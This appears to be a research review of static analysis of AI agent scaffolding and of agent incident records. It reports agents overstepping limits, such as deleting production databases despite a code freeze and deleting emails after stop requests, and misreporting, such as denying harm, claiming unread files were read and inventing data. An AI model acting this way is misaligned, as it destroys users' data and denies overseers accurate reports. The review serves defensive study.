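Without the step-level rules, recall drops to 50%. Those rules find 46 additional bugs, 37 of them in the first two rows, where required inputs and merge rules matter most.

It is a little odd that the graph's shape reveals half of the bugs in the benchmark when only a quarter of the reported bugs are structural. The benchmark may contain a larger share of wiring mistakes than the full set of reports, since wiring mistakes are easy to reproduce. Some warnings given for the wrong reason may also have been counted as correct, because Chen and colleagues counted a bug as found whichever rule reported it. This can't have inflated the recall by much, because at least 102 of the 113 warnings (covering 76% of the benchmark) disappeared when the bug was repaired.

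Six of the 11 false alarms came from Flowise and Langflow, two visual editors that supplied only 37 of the 135 pairs. The false-positive rate was about 16% for the visual editors and 5% for the other four frameworks, although the counts are small.

### What the recall figure leaves out

The 84% is a share of the faults that an analyzer could in principle detect. Bugs that left no trace in the graph were excluded from the benchmark and even from the set of 783, so APSIS could have perfect recall on this test and still miss most of the ways agents fail.

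The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody noticed. It has only nine cases involving roles or human checkpoints, so it is weak evidence about approvals. Requiring a minimal program probably helps APSIS too, since a real project may spread its workflow over many files and change it through settings.

The researchers may also have tested some rules on the same bugs they used to design them. They based their categories on 31 of the reports and don't say they excluded these from the benchmark. Even if all 31 are in the benchmark and APSIS found every one, its recall on the remaining bugs would be 82/104, or 79%, so this overlap can't explain most of the result. The researchers could also have adjusted the rules while working with the other reports, which is harder to rule out.

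APSIS found 36 new bugs in 21 public repositories, which is the best evidence that it works on unfamiliar code. Maintainers have fixed 33 of them and confirmed the other three. Two of the bugs made limits ineffective. In one project, the count of a sub-agent's failures reset to zero whenever the program rewrapped the sub-agent, so it never reached the maximum. In another, the step-limit check was in unreachable code.

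But Chen and colleagues don't report how many warnings APSIS gave in these projects, so its precision on real code is unknown and could be far below 91%. When IAL-Scan, the loop analyzer in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, was run on public projects, only a fifth of the candidates from its static part were confirmed as faults.

### How many warnings would be right

As the opening section showed, APSIS's precision would drop from 91% to about 54% if one workflow in ten were faulty instead of half. In general, if π is the share of workflows that are faulty, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

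precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

With one faulty workflow in a hundred, this gives

0.01 × 0.84 / (0.01 × 0.84 + 0.99 × 0.08) = 0.0084 / 0.0876 ≈ 10%.

Wrong warnings outnumber right ones once fewer than about 9% of workflows are faulty.

The estimate is also uncertain because it depends on 11 false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is about 5% to 14%, so the precision in the one-in-ten example could be from 40% to about two thirds.

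Nobody knows what share of workflows are faulty. APSIS found bugs in about half of roughly 40 projects, but the researchers chose those projects, and one project can contain many workflows. Workflows are probably faulty more often during development, so a developer who runs the analyzer early should get a higher ratio of correct warnings to false ones.

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they had written to include typical designs and known mistakes. Five (28%) had a structural defect: two had dead ends, one had an exit that no run could reach, one had a router with the wrong kind of edge, and one had a tool step that listed no tools. Of the 18, 56% had no human checkpoint. These rates don't show how common such problems are in practice, because they depend entirely on which workflows the researchers chose to write. Adding four more faulty workflows would have raised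 the defect rate to 41%.

Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't measure how often real workflows are faulty, but they call such defects "common", which this set can't show. All five structural warnings were right, but a check that is right only 55% of the time would get five out of five about once in 20 attempts.

Analyzers can perform worse in other people's tests than in their developers' own. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the security scanner Agent Audit on two popular agents while evaluating a rival tool in *AgentLens*. They confirmed none of Agent Audit's findings in one agent and three in the other, where many of its warnings were false alarms.

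### Other tools on the same benchmark

The frameworks' own validators found none of the 135 bugs, partly because the researchers collected only reported bugs, and developers fix the bugs a validator catches without reporting them.

CodeQL found 7%, and only 17% after the researchers extended it to read the workflow graphs. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) similarly reports that established analyzers found only 14–25% of the security flaws in agent software. The analyzers' rules mostly cover web applications and other conventional code, so the study adds rules for agents without changing the analyzers.

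Chen and colleagues also gave the workflows to three language models. The models had high recall, from 77% to 88%, but they also reported a bug in 49–67% of the repaired versions. Suppose a company has 200 workflows and 20 of them are faulty. At the benchmark's rates, it would get roughly these results:

| Reviewer | Faulty workflows flagged (of 20) | Sound workflows flagged (of 180) | Right warnings |
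|---|---|---|---|
| APSIS | 17 | 14 | 54% |
| CodeQL | 1 | 5 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 88 | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 97 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 18 | 121 | 13% |

If the company flagged every workflow, 10% of its warnings would be right, so the language models would do only slightly better. Their recall also includes lucky guesses, and it fell to between 39% and 44% when Chen and colleagues required a model to name the right category of bug.

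The set-up made the task hard for the models, however. Each received the source code without comments and had no tools. The prompt contained six questions, one for each category of fault, and a yes to any of them presumably counted as a warning. If the answers were independent, wrongly answering yes to 11–17% of the questions would be enough to produce these false-positive rates.

### Whether newer models close the gap

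OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than the ones in that comparison. The later tests used other kinds of code, so they are only indirect evidence about workflows.

Newer models find many more bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had models review code changes known to have introduced a bug. The best model in February 2026 found 47.7% of the bugs within its first five comments, and the best in July found 71.9%. The models did considerably worse on a company's private code, where recognizing a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. The study didn't measure false alarms.

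False alarms still look like a serious problem. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for security flaws in C and C++ functions. At its higher reasoning setting, the model flagged 94% of the vulnerable functions but also 54% of the repaired ones. GPT-5.5 had about the same false-positive rate on the workflows.

Some of those extra warnings may be right. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, point out that a repaired version is known to be free of only one flaw, so a reviewer may have found a different one. Pinzger and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Opus 5.5 classified 42% of the pairs correctly by the plain standard. It classified 75.5% correctly by a second standard, which required a correct explanation of the original flaw and counted a warning on repaired code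 as false only if it described the repaired flaw. Nobody checked whether the remaining warnings described real flaws, so many could still be wrong. The same caveat applies to APSIS's 11 false alarms.

On small programs, models can do better. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) had a coding agent judge 300 short programs and let it run code. The agent rejected all 157 buggy programs, but also 26 of the 143 correct ones (18%). Running code helped less than it could have, because in 168 of the 171 runs where the agent used commands, it replaced the program with its own fix and then ran only the fix.

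A model's account of its own review may also be wrong. In one case from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reported reading all of about 100 configuration files, but it had never opened 22 of them, including the one with the only planted defect. A static analyzer can also skip code it can't read, but its developer can have it list every file it processed.

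Newer models have probably caught up with APSIS on recall, but there is no good evidence that they have caught up on false alarms. Their one clear advantage is that they can read an agent written in any framework or none.

### Using a model to check the warnings

Language models may be more useful for checking an analyzer's warnings than for replacing the analyzer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier work in which coding agents filtered out most of the false alarms from security analyzers but risked discarding real flaws too. IAL-Scan already uses a language model this way.

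*Wake 5* (2026) tested three models on 134 cases in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. With static-analysis tools available, the best model confirmed 38 of the 55 cases that were real bugs and wrongly confirmed 9 of the 79 that were not. The task seems closer to checking a warning than to searching a whole program.

At those rates, the company with 200 workflows could pass APSIS's 31 warnings to the model and keep about 12 correct warnings and 2 false ones. The model would also discard about 5 correct warnings. Results on smart contracts may not carry over to agents, but they suggest that a filter could remove many of the false alarms if a company is willing to miss more faults.

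The tools made less difference. They raised the three models' precision by 1.3 to 6.1 percentage points, but two of the models found slightly fewer bugs with them.

### What developers and companies do

Frameworks check some basic properties when they build a workflow. Haystack, for example, rejects a connection between steps whose data types don't match, but LangGraph accepts a step that nothing leads to. Chen and colleagues found that the frameworks' validators also don't check whether parallel writes have a merge rule or whether an agent has tools its role shouldn't include.

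In *AGENTSEC09-BP01 Integrate AI-powered vulnerability scanning across the development lifecycle*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists relying on rule-based static analysis alone as a common mistake. AWS argues that rules for known flaws miss problems in how agents work together, such as a faulty chain of authorizations. It recommends having AI review the design documents, every code change and the deployed application.

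The argument is convincing for general-purpose rules, as CodeQL's 7% shows, but less so for tools like APSIS, whose rules describe how agents' steps work together. The page gives no accuracy figures, and the product it recommends for all three stages is AWS's own. The results above do support its advice to add a second stage of checking to remove false alarms.

OWASP, a software security organization, has published a list of the top ten security risks for language-model applications and another for agents. Developers have to turn the listed risks, such as tool misuse and abuse of privileges, into checks. Xavier and colleagues, for instance, based a rule against destructive operations on the entry about excessive agency in the language-model list.

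Several open-source scanners apply such rules to agent workflows. FlowSentry has 18 rules for workflows made in the visual editor n8n, each mapped to OWASP's list of security risks for agents. It checks for problems such as passwords in the workflow file and credentials with too many permissions, and it can block a release when it finds one. Agentic Workflow Guard covers more editors, including Flowise and Langflow, and also checks the configuration of MCP servers. Both scanners mainly look for security problems, so they are more like the permission checks than the searches for dead ends.

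Developers already use this kind of tool for ordinary automation. Users of GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts when code changes, can check their workflow files for dangerous settings with an analyzer called zizmor. Trail of Bits' *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026) describes an attack in March 2026 that exploited such a setting to steal credentials, which the attackers used to plant malicious code in LiteLLM, a software package. Analyzers also need upkeep. According to the post, after GitHub began to support an additional piece of syntax, zizmor could only partly analyze the files that used it, and full support took a three-month collaboration. Tools for agent frameworks, which change quickly, will need similar work.

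AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub offer agents that review code changes for security flaws, according to Yang, Yang and colleagues. This doesn't show whether the companies check the workflow graphs and permissions of their own agents before releasing them.

There appear to be no public figures on how many teams run these analyzers on their agents, but indirect evidence suggests that few do. APSIS found bugs in projects from NVIDIA and LangChain, including some in example code that other developers copy. A routine check of the same kind would have caught these bugs earlier. Many teams couldn't use APSIS or Agentproof because they wrote their agents without a framework.

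## What incident records say about how agents cause harm

Even an analyzer with no false alarms would prevent little harm if the faults it finds rarely hurt anyone. Bug reports can't show how often those faults cause harm, because developers report faults that annoy them along with faults that cause damage. Incident records start from the harm. Researchers published three large collections of them between September and November 2026.

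### How much of the harm had no attacker

In a no-attacker incident, an agent causes harm although nobody was trying to manipulate it. Missing limits or approvals can lead to these incidents, so checking scaffolding is more valuable if these incidents account for a larger share of all harm.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, cataloged 487 public reports of agent failures and weaknesses. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, incident databases and the press, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record needs a source that the researchers could open and a quotation from it that establishes the event. Most of the records describe harm that could happen rather than harm that did:

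| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody observed an attack or an attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| A system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A researcher or company disclosed a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

The paper's breakdowns imply that 44 of the 92 failures without an attacker involved physical machines that don't run on generative AI, and that in another 10 the AI system didn't take the harmful action itself. This leaves 38 failures by generative agents, 34 of which did real harm. Attacks on or using such agents did real harm in another 44 cases, and disclosures and demonstrations did in three. So 34 of the 81 harmful records, or about 42%, had no attacker.

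*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher share of incidents with no attacker. Its catalog, part of the ROGUE-AI project, covers January 2025 to October 2026 and contains 199 incidents in which an agent chose an action, took it through a tool, and thereby caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Of these, 72 did harm outside demonstrations, company tests and threat reports, and 62 of those 72 (86%) had no attacker.

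Definitions probably account for much of the gap. ROGUE-AI leaves out agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, and it counts ten attack campaigns from threat reports separately. Adding those ten would lower its share of no-attacker incidents to 76%. The registry also goes back to 2022, while most of ROGUE-AI's no-attacker incidents date from 2026. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have affected what they looked for. No-attacker incidents clearly make up a large part of the recorded harm, but they may not be the great majority.

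ROGUE-AI also assigns each incident a main cause. For the 72 incidents in the wild, these were the most common:

| Cause | Incidents | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | Acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount |
| Unchecked authority | 21 | Took a drastic step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require |
| Goal overreach | 10 | Went beyond its task |
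| Instruction disregard | 7 | Broke an explicit rule, such as a ban on changes |

Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 incidents. The figure for unchecked authority probably understates how often a missing approval or limit played a part, because the labelers used that label only when no other cause fit. If an agent deleted the wrong database with a credential it never needed, the cause is labeled as a wrong target. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, since another model that relabeled the 72 incidents chose the same cause for 55.

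### What the records leave out

Nobody records how many times agents run without doing harm, so these shares can't be read as failure rates. The counts also depend on who publishes incident reports. One independent research site supplied 75 of the registry's 336 records of generative agents that took actions.

In those 336 records, 8% of the cases involving assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of the cases involving fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues draw no conclusion about autonomy from this difference, because disclosures and demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm, make up 92% of the assistant records but only 44% of the records on fully autonomous agents.

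Two other gaps matter more for checking scaffolding. The registry has a field for the tools an agent could use, but its value is unknown in all 487 records. In 390 records, the sources also don't state how the controls around the agent performed. If the shop's refund agent paid out $4,000 by mistake, a typical record would describe the payment but not whether the tool had a limit or whether an employee had approved the payment. The registry therefore can't show whether a permission check would have helped. It is also missing most of the incidents that such checks prevented, because companies seldom report a control that worked.

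### Rebuilding incidents with and without the hazard

ROGUE-AI gets around some of these gaps by experiment. It treats each report as a claim that some hazard H in the agent's surroundings led to harm h. A team of AI agents then builds two offline versions of the situation that differ only in the hazard. In one pair, the tests of a software project erase the live database in the first version and a temporary database in the second, which is called the matched control. The effect of the hazard on a model M is the difference between two probabilities:

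τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here do(H) means that the experimenters inserted the hazard, and do(¬H) means that they left it out. If the agent does harm only when the hazard is present, the hazard caused the harm, rather than the task or the prompt. The experimenters use ordinary code to check the final files, accounts and messages for harm. The agents' own reports are unreliable. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

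Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models three times in each version. These are the shares of sessions with harm when the hazard was present:

| Model | No attacker | Prompt injection and similar | All attackers | All replications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 16% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 26% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 13% | 19% |
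| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 32% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 37% | 33% |

Harm occurred in at most 1% of control sessions, so the hazards clearly mattered. All five models did more harm without an attacker than under prompt injection, though the difference for DeepSeek was tiny. Attacks overall caused harm more often than prompt injection alone, mainly because malicious tools and packages caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions.

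These rates don't measure how often deployed agents do harm, because all of these sessions contained a hazard. Newer models may do harm less often. On 63 of the replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five older models on the same 63.

The project's headline claim that it reproduced the harm in 89% of replications is generous. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused the harm in 57 of 108 replications (53%). Another 39 reproduced it only with an older or weaker model or in later rounds, for example after the researchers gave the agent more turns or restored a missing detail of the product.

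The choice of model explained 2% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between replications explained 75%. This partly supports the central claim that an agent's surroundings determine much of its harmful behavior in advance, but those surroundings include the task and the data as well as the scaffolding. The hazard is usually in the data that tools return, such as a configuration file that points to the live database or an amount in an unexpected unit. An analyzer can't inspect this data before the agent runs, but it can check whether the agent holds a credential for the live database and whether anyone must confirm a deletion.

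### Why the agents went ahead

The agents mostly caused harm while doing what they were asked to do. A model acting as judge read 164 harmful sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, a tool had already returned evidence of the hazard, such as a list of files with no content, but the agent never named the hazard before acting.

To find out what would have stopped the agents, the researchers changed one thing at a time. They used only replications where a model had done harm in at least two of its three main sessions, so the rates start very high:

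| Change | Sessions with harm, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| No change | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool result | 83–98% |
| A safe way to do the task exists | 67–100% |
| The user's message repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| A note states the hazard | 58–82% |
| The task names the safe way | 17–60% |
| A note states the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |

Repeating a rule did little to prevent harm, but stating the consequence helped a lot, especially for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions with that note. Suppose the shop's order records list amounts in cents and its payment tool expects dollars. A useful warning after each lookup would be that copying the amount pays the customer a hundred times too much. But someone has to know about the hazard to write that warning, and many of the companies in these incidents presumably didn't.

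The researchers also cut off 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again under various edits. In 63 sessions, removing the task's request for the step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the harm. In 53, a warning about the hazard had the same effect wherever it appeared, which suggests that the agent had never recognized the danger. In another 42, which are more worrying, the model usually took the step despite an explicit warning right before it. Gemini and DeepSeek account for 37 of these. Developers using such models need a control outside the model.

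### Which defenses prevented the harm

About half of the replications also ran with defenses, which the researchers took from the incident reports or the companies' later repairs. For some, they wrote an adaptive variant that attempts the same harm in a way the defense might not recognize. Adding up the five models' results gives:

| Defense | Harmful sessions | With the adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
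| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as allowlists, spending caps and narrower credentials | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by the user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

(The rows cover different replications, so small differences between them mean little.)

Data-flow tracking records where data came from and uses this to decide what an agent may do with it. It held up well because rewording a request doesn't change the origin of the data. Many of the tool checks failed under the adaptive variants because they matched only the form of an action. For example, one scanned outgoing messages for account balances but missed balances in an attached file. An analyzer that only confirms that a check exists would report both defenses as present, although one is much easier to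 get around.

The perfect score overstates how well confirmation would work in practice, because the "user" was a program that approved only actions the task called for. The tests of human approval described earlier showed that real people are far less reliable. Confirmation can also lower the share of tasks a model completes. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defense, though the other four models completed a larger share with confirmation.

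### Whether the people involved could have stopped it

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, looked at incidents from the side of the people affected. They read 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents. An incident can belong to several. The researchers define agents broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants, and in 453 incidents a person took part in every exchange. The other 242, in which the agent worked by itself for a time, are closer to the agents discussed here. The six most common breakdowns among those 242 were:

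| Breakdown | Person involved throughout (453) | Agent working alone (242) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Nobody had time to stop a visible failure | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Users couldn't tell where information came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| An error went unnoticed until it affected something else | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| Users couldn't easily pause or restrict the agent | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
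| Permission for one purpose extended to others | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |

Agents exceeded their task equally often in both groups, but people rarely lacked time to step in unless the agent was working alone. The records don't show how common these problems are in practice, and the second group is also more recent. Still, the pattern makes sense because an agent with broad permissions can delete a database in seconds, so a stop button can't replace approval before the deletion.

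Some of these breakdowns correspond to faults an analyzer could look for, such as a credential that stays valid after it is no longer needed or a drastic action with no checkpoint before it. But the researchers found that neither database records whether a checkpoint existed, how many actions the agent took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result.

### Faults that fill bug trackers but not incident records

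Stalls, deadlocks and lost updates hardly appear in any of these collections, although related faults are common in bug trackers. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark for APSIS, stalls, endless loops and damaged shared data account for 69 of the 135 bugs. A separate study, *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers 255 bugs that arise when the surrounding code mishandles a particular kind of reply from the model. Of these, 33 are retry loops and 9 are hangs.

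None of ROGUE-AI's causes describes an agent that stalls or loses data through a collision. The nearest is "failure escalation", in which an agent's attempt to recover from an error escalates into the harm. It accounts for 2 of the 199 incidents.

Part of the difference comes from the selection rules. ROGUE-AI counts only harm from an action taken through a tool, so a case where an agent just stops doesn't count. The study of breakdowns between people and agents excludes failures entirely among agents, which rules out most deadlocks unless the consequences reach people.

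The collections also cover different kinds of agents. Chen and colleagues took their bugs from orchestration frameworks, where developers connect steps and parallel branches. Coding agents, most of which are built around a single loop with no branches to join, account for 67 of ROGUE-AI's 199 incidents. Only 5 of the 199 involve customer-facing agents like the shop's, so refund workflows could deadlock often without affecting these statistics.

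Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, come closest to a fair comparison, because they searched bug trackers for harm. From 16,586 reports about AI coding tools, they confirmed 547 safety failures, of which they rated 326 as high or critical in severity. A failure can have several labels:

| Kind of failure | Reports |
|---|---|
| Broke an instruction or constraint | 221 |
| Destroyed data, code or files | 134 |
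| Bypassed an access control | 100 |
| Exhausted computing resources | 14 |
| Got stuck in a loop | 2 |

These bug reports resemble the incident records much more than the APSIS benchmark, even though they come from bug trackers. Al Hasan and Biswas discarded bugs with no effect on the user's systems, which may have removed most of the ordinary loops and hangs.

### Why so few of them become incidents

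One explanation is that developers catch these faults early. This is plausible for faults that show up in every run, such as two parallel steps that always write the same field and crash LangGraph. Most of the faults in Shah and colleagues' sample came from frameworks, and the developers who use those frameworks may well have encountered them while building an agent. But early testing can miss other faults, such as NVIDIA's missing merge rule, which causes problems only with large batches.

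Another explanation is that these failures do less harm. The coding-tool reports support this for loops and stalls, since people do report them, but few remain once researchers keep only harmful cases. A customer whose refund is stuck will usually write again, and an employee can pay it. That is easier to fix than a deleted database whose backups are gone too. A runaway loop can cost a great deal, but it normally ends when it hits a spending limit or someone notices an unexpected bill.

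The third possibility is that nobody notices the error. Of the 255 bugs in the model-harness study, 108 were silent errors, the largest group, and 71 were crashes. The count includes only silent errors that somebody eventually discovered. In one case, the code condensed a long conversation and dropped the record of the agent's edits. The agent then started over with a new plan, and the user got no warning.

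This third explanation is weak for stalls, because someone is usually waiting for the result, but much stronger for lost updates. A report that contains one batch's summary instead of two may look normal, and a shop may blame the customer when a new address disappears. The lack of such incidents is therefore reasonable evidence that stalls seldom do serious harm, but poor evidence that lost updates are harmless. Companies could check by searching their agents' logs for overwritten data, as Khan did in test workflows, but nobody appears to have published such a search of deployed agents.

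## Which reported incidents a check of the scaffolding would have flagged

The large incident collections omit most details of the agents' scaffolding, but a few victims have published fuller accounts. Five incidents are documented well enough to work out what made the harm possible, who could have found it beforehand, and what would have gone wrong anyway.

### One database for testing and for customers

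In July 2025, SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software. After nine days, the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. SaaStr says it lost 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, so the agent wasn't supposed to change anything. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had given it eleven warnings in capital letters.

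The agent could delete live data because Replit used one database for both development and the published app, which SaaStr didn't know. A permission graph would have shown that the agent's development tools connected directly to the customers' data. An analyzer could also have compared the two environments' database addresses and warned that they were the same. A check for missing approval would also have produced a warning, because the freeze was only an instruction to the model and no code enforced it.

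Replit could have run these checks, but SaaStr probably couldn't, because the database setup was part of Replit's platform. Within days of the deletion, Replit announced separate databases and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. The agent now reads live data through a read-only copy, according to Replit's documentation.

ROGUE-AI's replication is good evidence that sharing the database was dangerous. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with a shared database, and in none of 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary one. But the replication doesn't explain why Replit's agent acted as it did. In the replication, running the project's tests resets a table in the live database, whereas SaaStr says the agent "panicked" when its queries returned nothing and then ran destructive commands. Wang and colleagues also ran the same test in six more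 sessions with the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, and both asked for permission because of the freeze.

With separate databases, Replit's agent might still have ignored the freeze and deleted test data or changed code. SaaStr doubts that even the planning mode can enforce a freeze. The agent also falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data, which nearly stopped SaaStr from trying. An analyzer can't predict a false claim, but it could have found that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which is one likely reason it made this claim. Lemkin had other complaints that no check of the code would have anticipated. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports his claim that the agent hid bugs by inventing data and reports.

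### A token made for domain names

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies to manage their bookings. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database with a single request to Railway, its hosting provider. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent had been working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

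Crane and Railway agree on most of what happened with the credential. The agent found a Railway API token in a file on the user's machine. Crane says he created the token to add and remove custom domains, and that the file had nothing to do with the agent's task. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the token had access to the entire account, the broadest level available.

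Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full permissions. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear. According to Railway's documentation, a project token gives access to one environment in one project.

Each seems to be partly right. Apart from a login method for outside apps, Railway's levels limit where a token works rather than what it can do, and Crane needed a token that could only manage domains. If those domains belonged to the live app, even a project token would have needed access to the production environment, where it might well have been able to delete the volume.

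An analyzer that read only the agent's configuration would have missed the token, because nobody had given it to the agent. A scan for stray keys could have found the token if it covered the file containing the token and recognized its format. The analyzer would then have needed information from Railway about what the token could do.

Two more hazards were in Railway's service. Its dashboard let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its API deleted a volume immediately. The deletion also removed the volume's backups from the customer's view. Crane found a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups." A careful reviewer could have found it before the deletion, but only by looking well beyond the agent's code.

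Chen and colleagues call the incident a workflow bug and attribute it to an over-privileged credential and a missing confirmation step. That diagnosis is reasonable, but their analyzer, APSIS, couldn't have found these faults in advance, because it reads workflows written in particular frameworks and this was a ready-made coding agent using a token that wasn't part of any workflow. Crane could inspect his own files and settings but not the code of Cursor or Railway. Neither he nor Abdelwahab says whether Cursor was set to run commands without asking. If it was, that setting was another fault, and an analyzer could have flagged it.

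When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Agents' accounts of their own actions are unreliable, so this may not be the real reason. If it is, nothing in the code would have revealed the guess beforehand. The project's written rules also prohibited destructive commands, but they didn't stop the agent, just as SaaStr's instructions in capital letters hadn't.

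Railway later recovered all the data, and deletions through its API can now be undone within 48 hours. The undo feature would have made the mistake much easier to repair, but the customers' booking system would still have been down until the data was restored.

### A deletion the user agreed to

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and related subjects. On February 26, 2026, Claude Code deleted the live infrastructure of its course platform, including two and a half years of students' work. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and records the ones it manages in a state file. Grigorev's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, gives this sequence:

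| What happened | What the state file in use listed |
|---|---|
| Grigorev started work on a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. | Nothing |
| Claude Code began to create resources that already existed, until he stopped it. | The duplicates |
| Claude Code deleted duplicates one by one while he copied over the old Terraform folder. | The remaining duplicates |
| Claude Code unpacked the folder and replaced the state file with the old one. | The live course platform |
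| Claude Code ran `terraform destroy`. | The live course platform, which Terraform then deleted |

Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the loss of the platform. `terraform destroy` would have deleted only the duplicates while the old state file was missing, but it could also delete the platform once that file was in place.

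A scanner could have found the main faults in Grigorev's setup from his files and settings. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts. A single state file covered both the development and production versions of his platform, and he was adding a second project to the same setup. He also hadn't turned on deletion protection for the database, although both Terraform and AWS, his cloud provider, offer it. Turning it on would have been the most reliable of the three fixes, because the command would have failed even if neither Grigorev nor the agent had caught the mistake.

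An approval step might not have helped. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says the agent suggested `terraform destroy` and he thought it made sense. He would presumably have approved it at a prompt too, since he didn't know the agent had replaced the state file. A prompt that listed the resources the command would destroy would have given him a much better chance of noticing the problem.

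He was also counting on the nightly backups, but AWS had deleted them along with the database. His files didn't show that AWS would delete the backups, so a check would have needed to include AWS's rules. AWS's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Grigorev did get one correct warning in advance, when Claude Code advised him to keep the new project separate. He refused because sharing would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He could easily have rejected the same advice from a static analyzer. He has since separated the projects, turned on deletion protection and set up independent backups, and he now runs Terraform commands himself.

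Wang and colleagues tested an agent that could run `terraform destroy` with an old state file. The agent caused no harm in 12 sessions with two models, which covered both the companies' own products and the researchers' test program. The earlier conversation, in which Grigorev went along with the idea, may be hard to rebuild from a report.

### An instruction that disappeared

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, used OpenClaw, an open-source assistant running on a Mac mini at her home, to sort her email. According to Goldman (2026), she had safely tried it on a test inbox for weeks before connecting her real one. In a post that Willison quotes, Yue says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

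Yue's real inbox was so large that the conversation no longer fit in the model's context window. OpenClaw then compacted the conversation by replacing earlier messages with a summary, which left out her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails. Yue told it to stop three times in about two minutes, but it continued until she ran to the computer. Goldman reports that it deleted her entire inbox, while Wang and colleagues report that it deleted more than 200 emails.

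Someone reading the code could have seen that the sentence was the only thing preventing a deletion, although they couldn't have predicted that this summary would drop it. A check with the delete operation on its list of sensitive tools would have found a path to deletion with no human checkpoint, even while Yue was still using the test inbox. Her weeks of testing couldn't reveal the problem because the test inbox never became large enough to trigger compaction.

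Yue could have run this check because she had the program and its instruction files. She could also have checked whether OpenClaw reads new messages between actions. If it doesn't, a user can't stop it by sending a message.

The lost instruction may not fully explain the deletion. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find and may have missed one. An approval checkpoint in the code would have stopped the deletion whichever of the two causes led the model to act.

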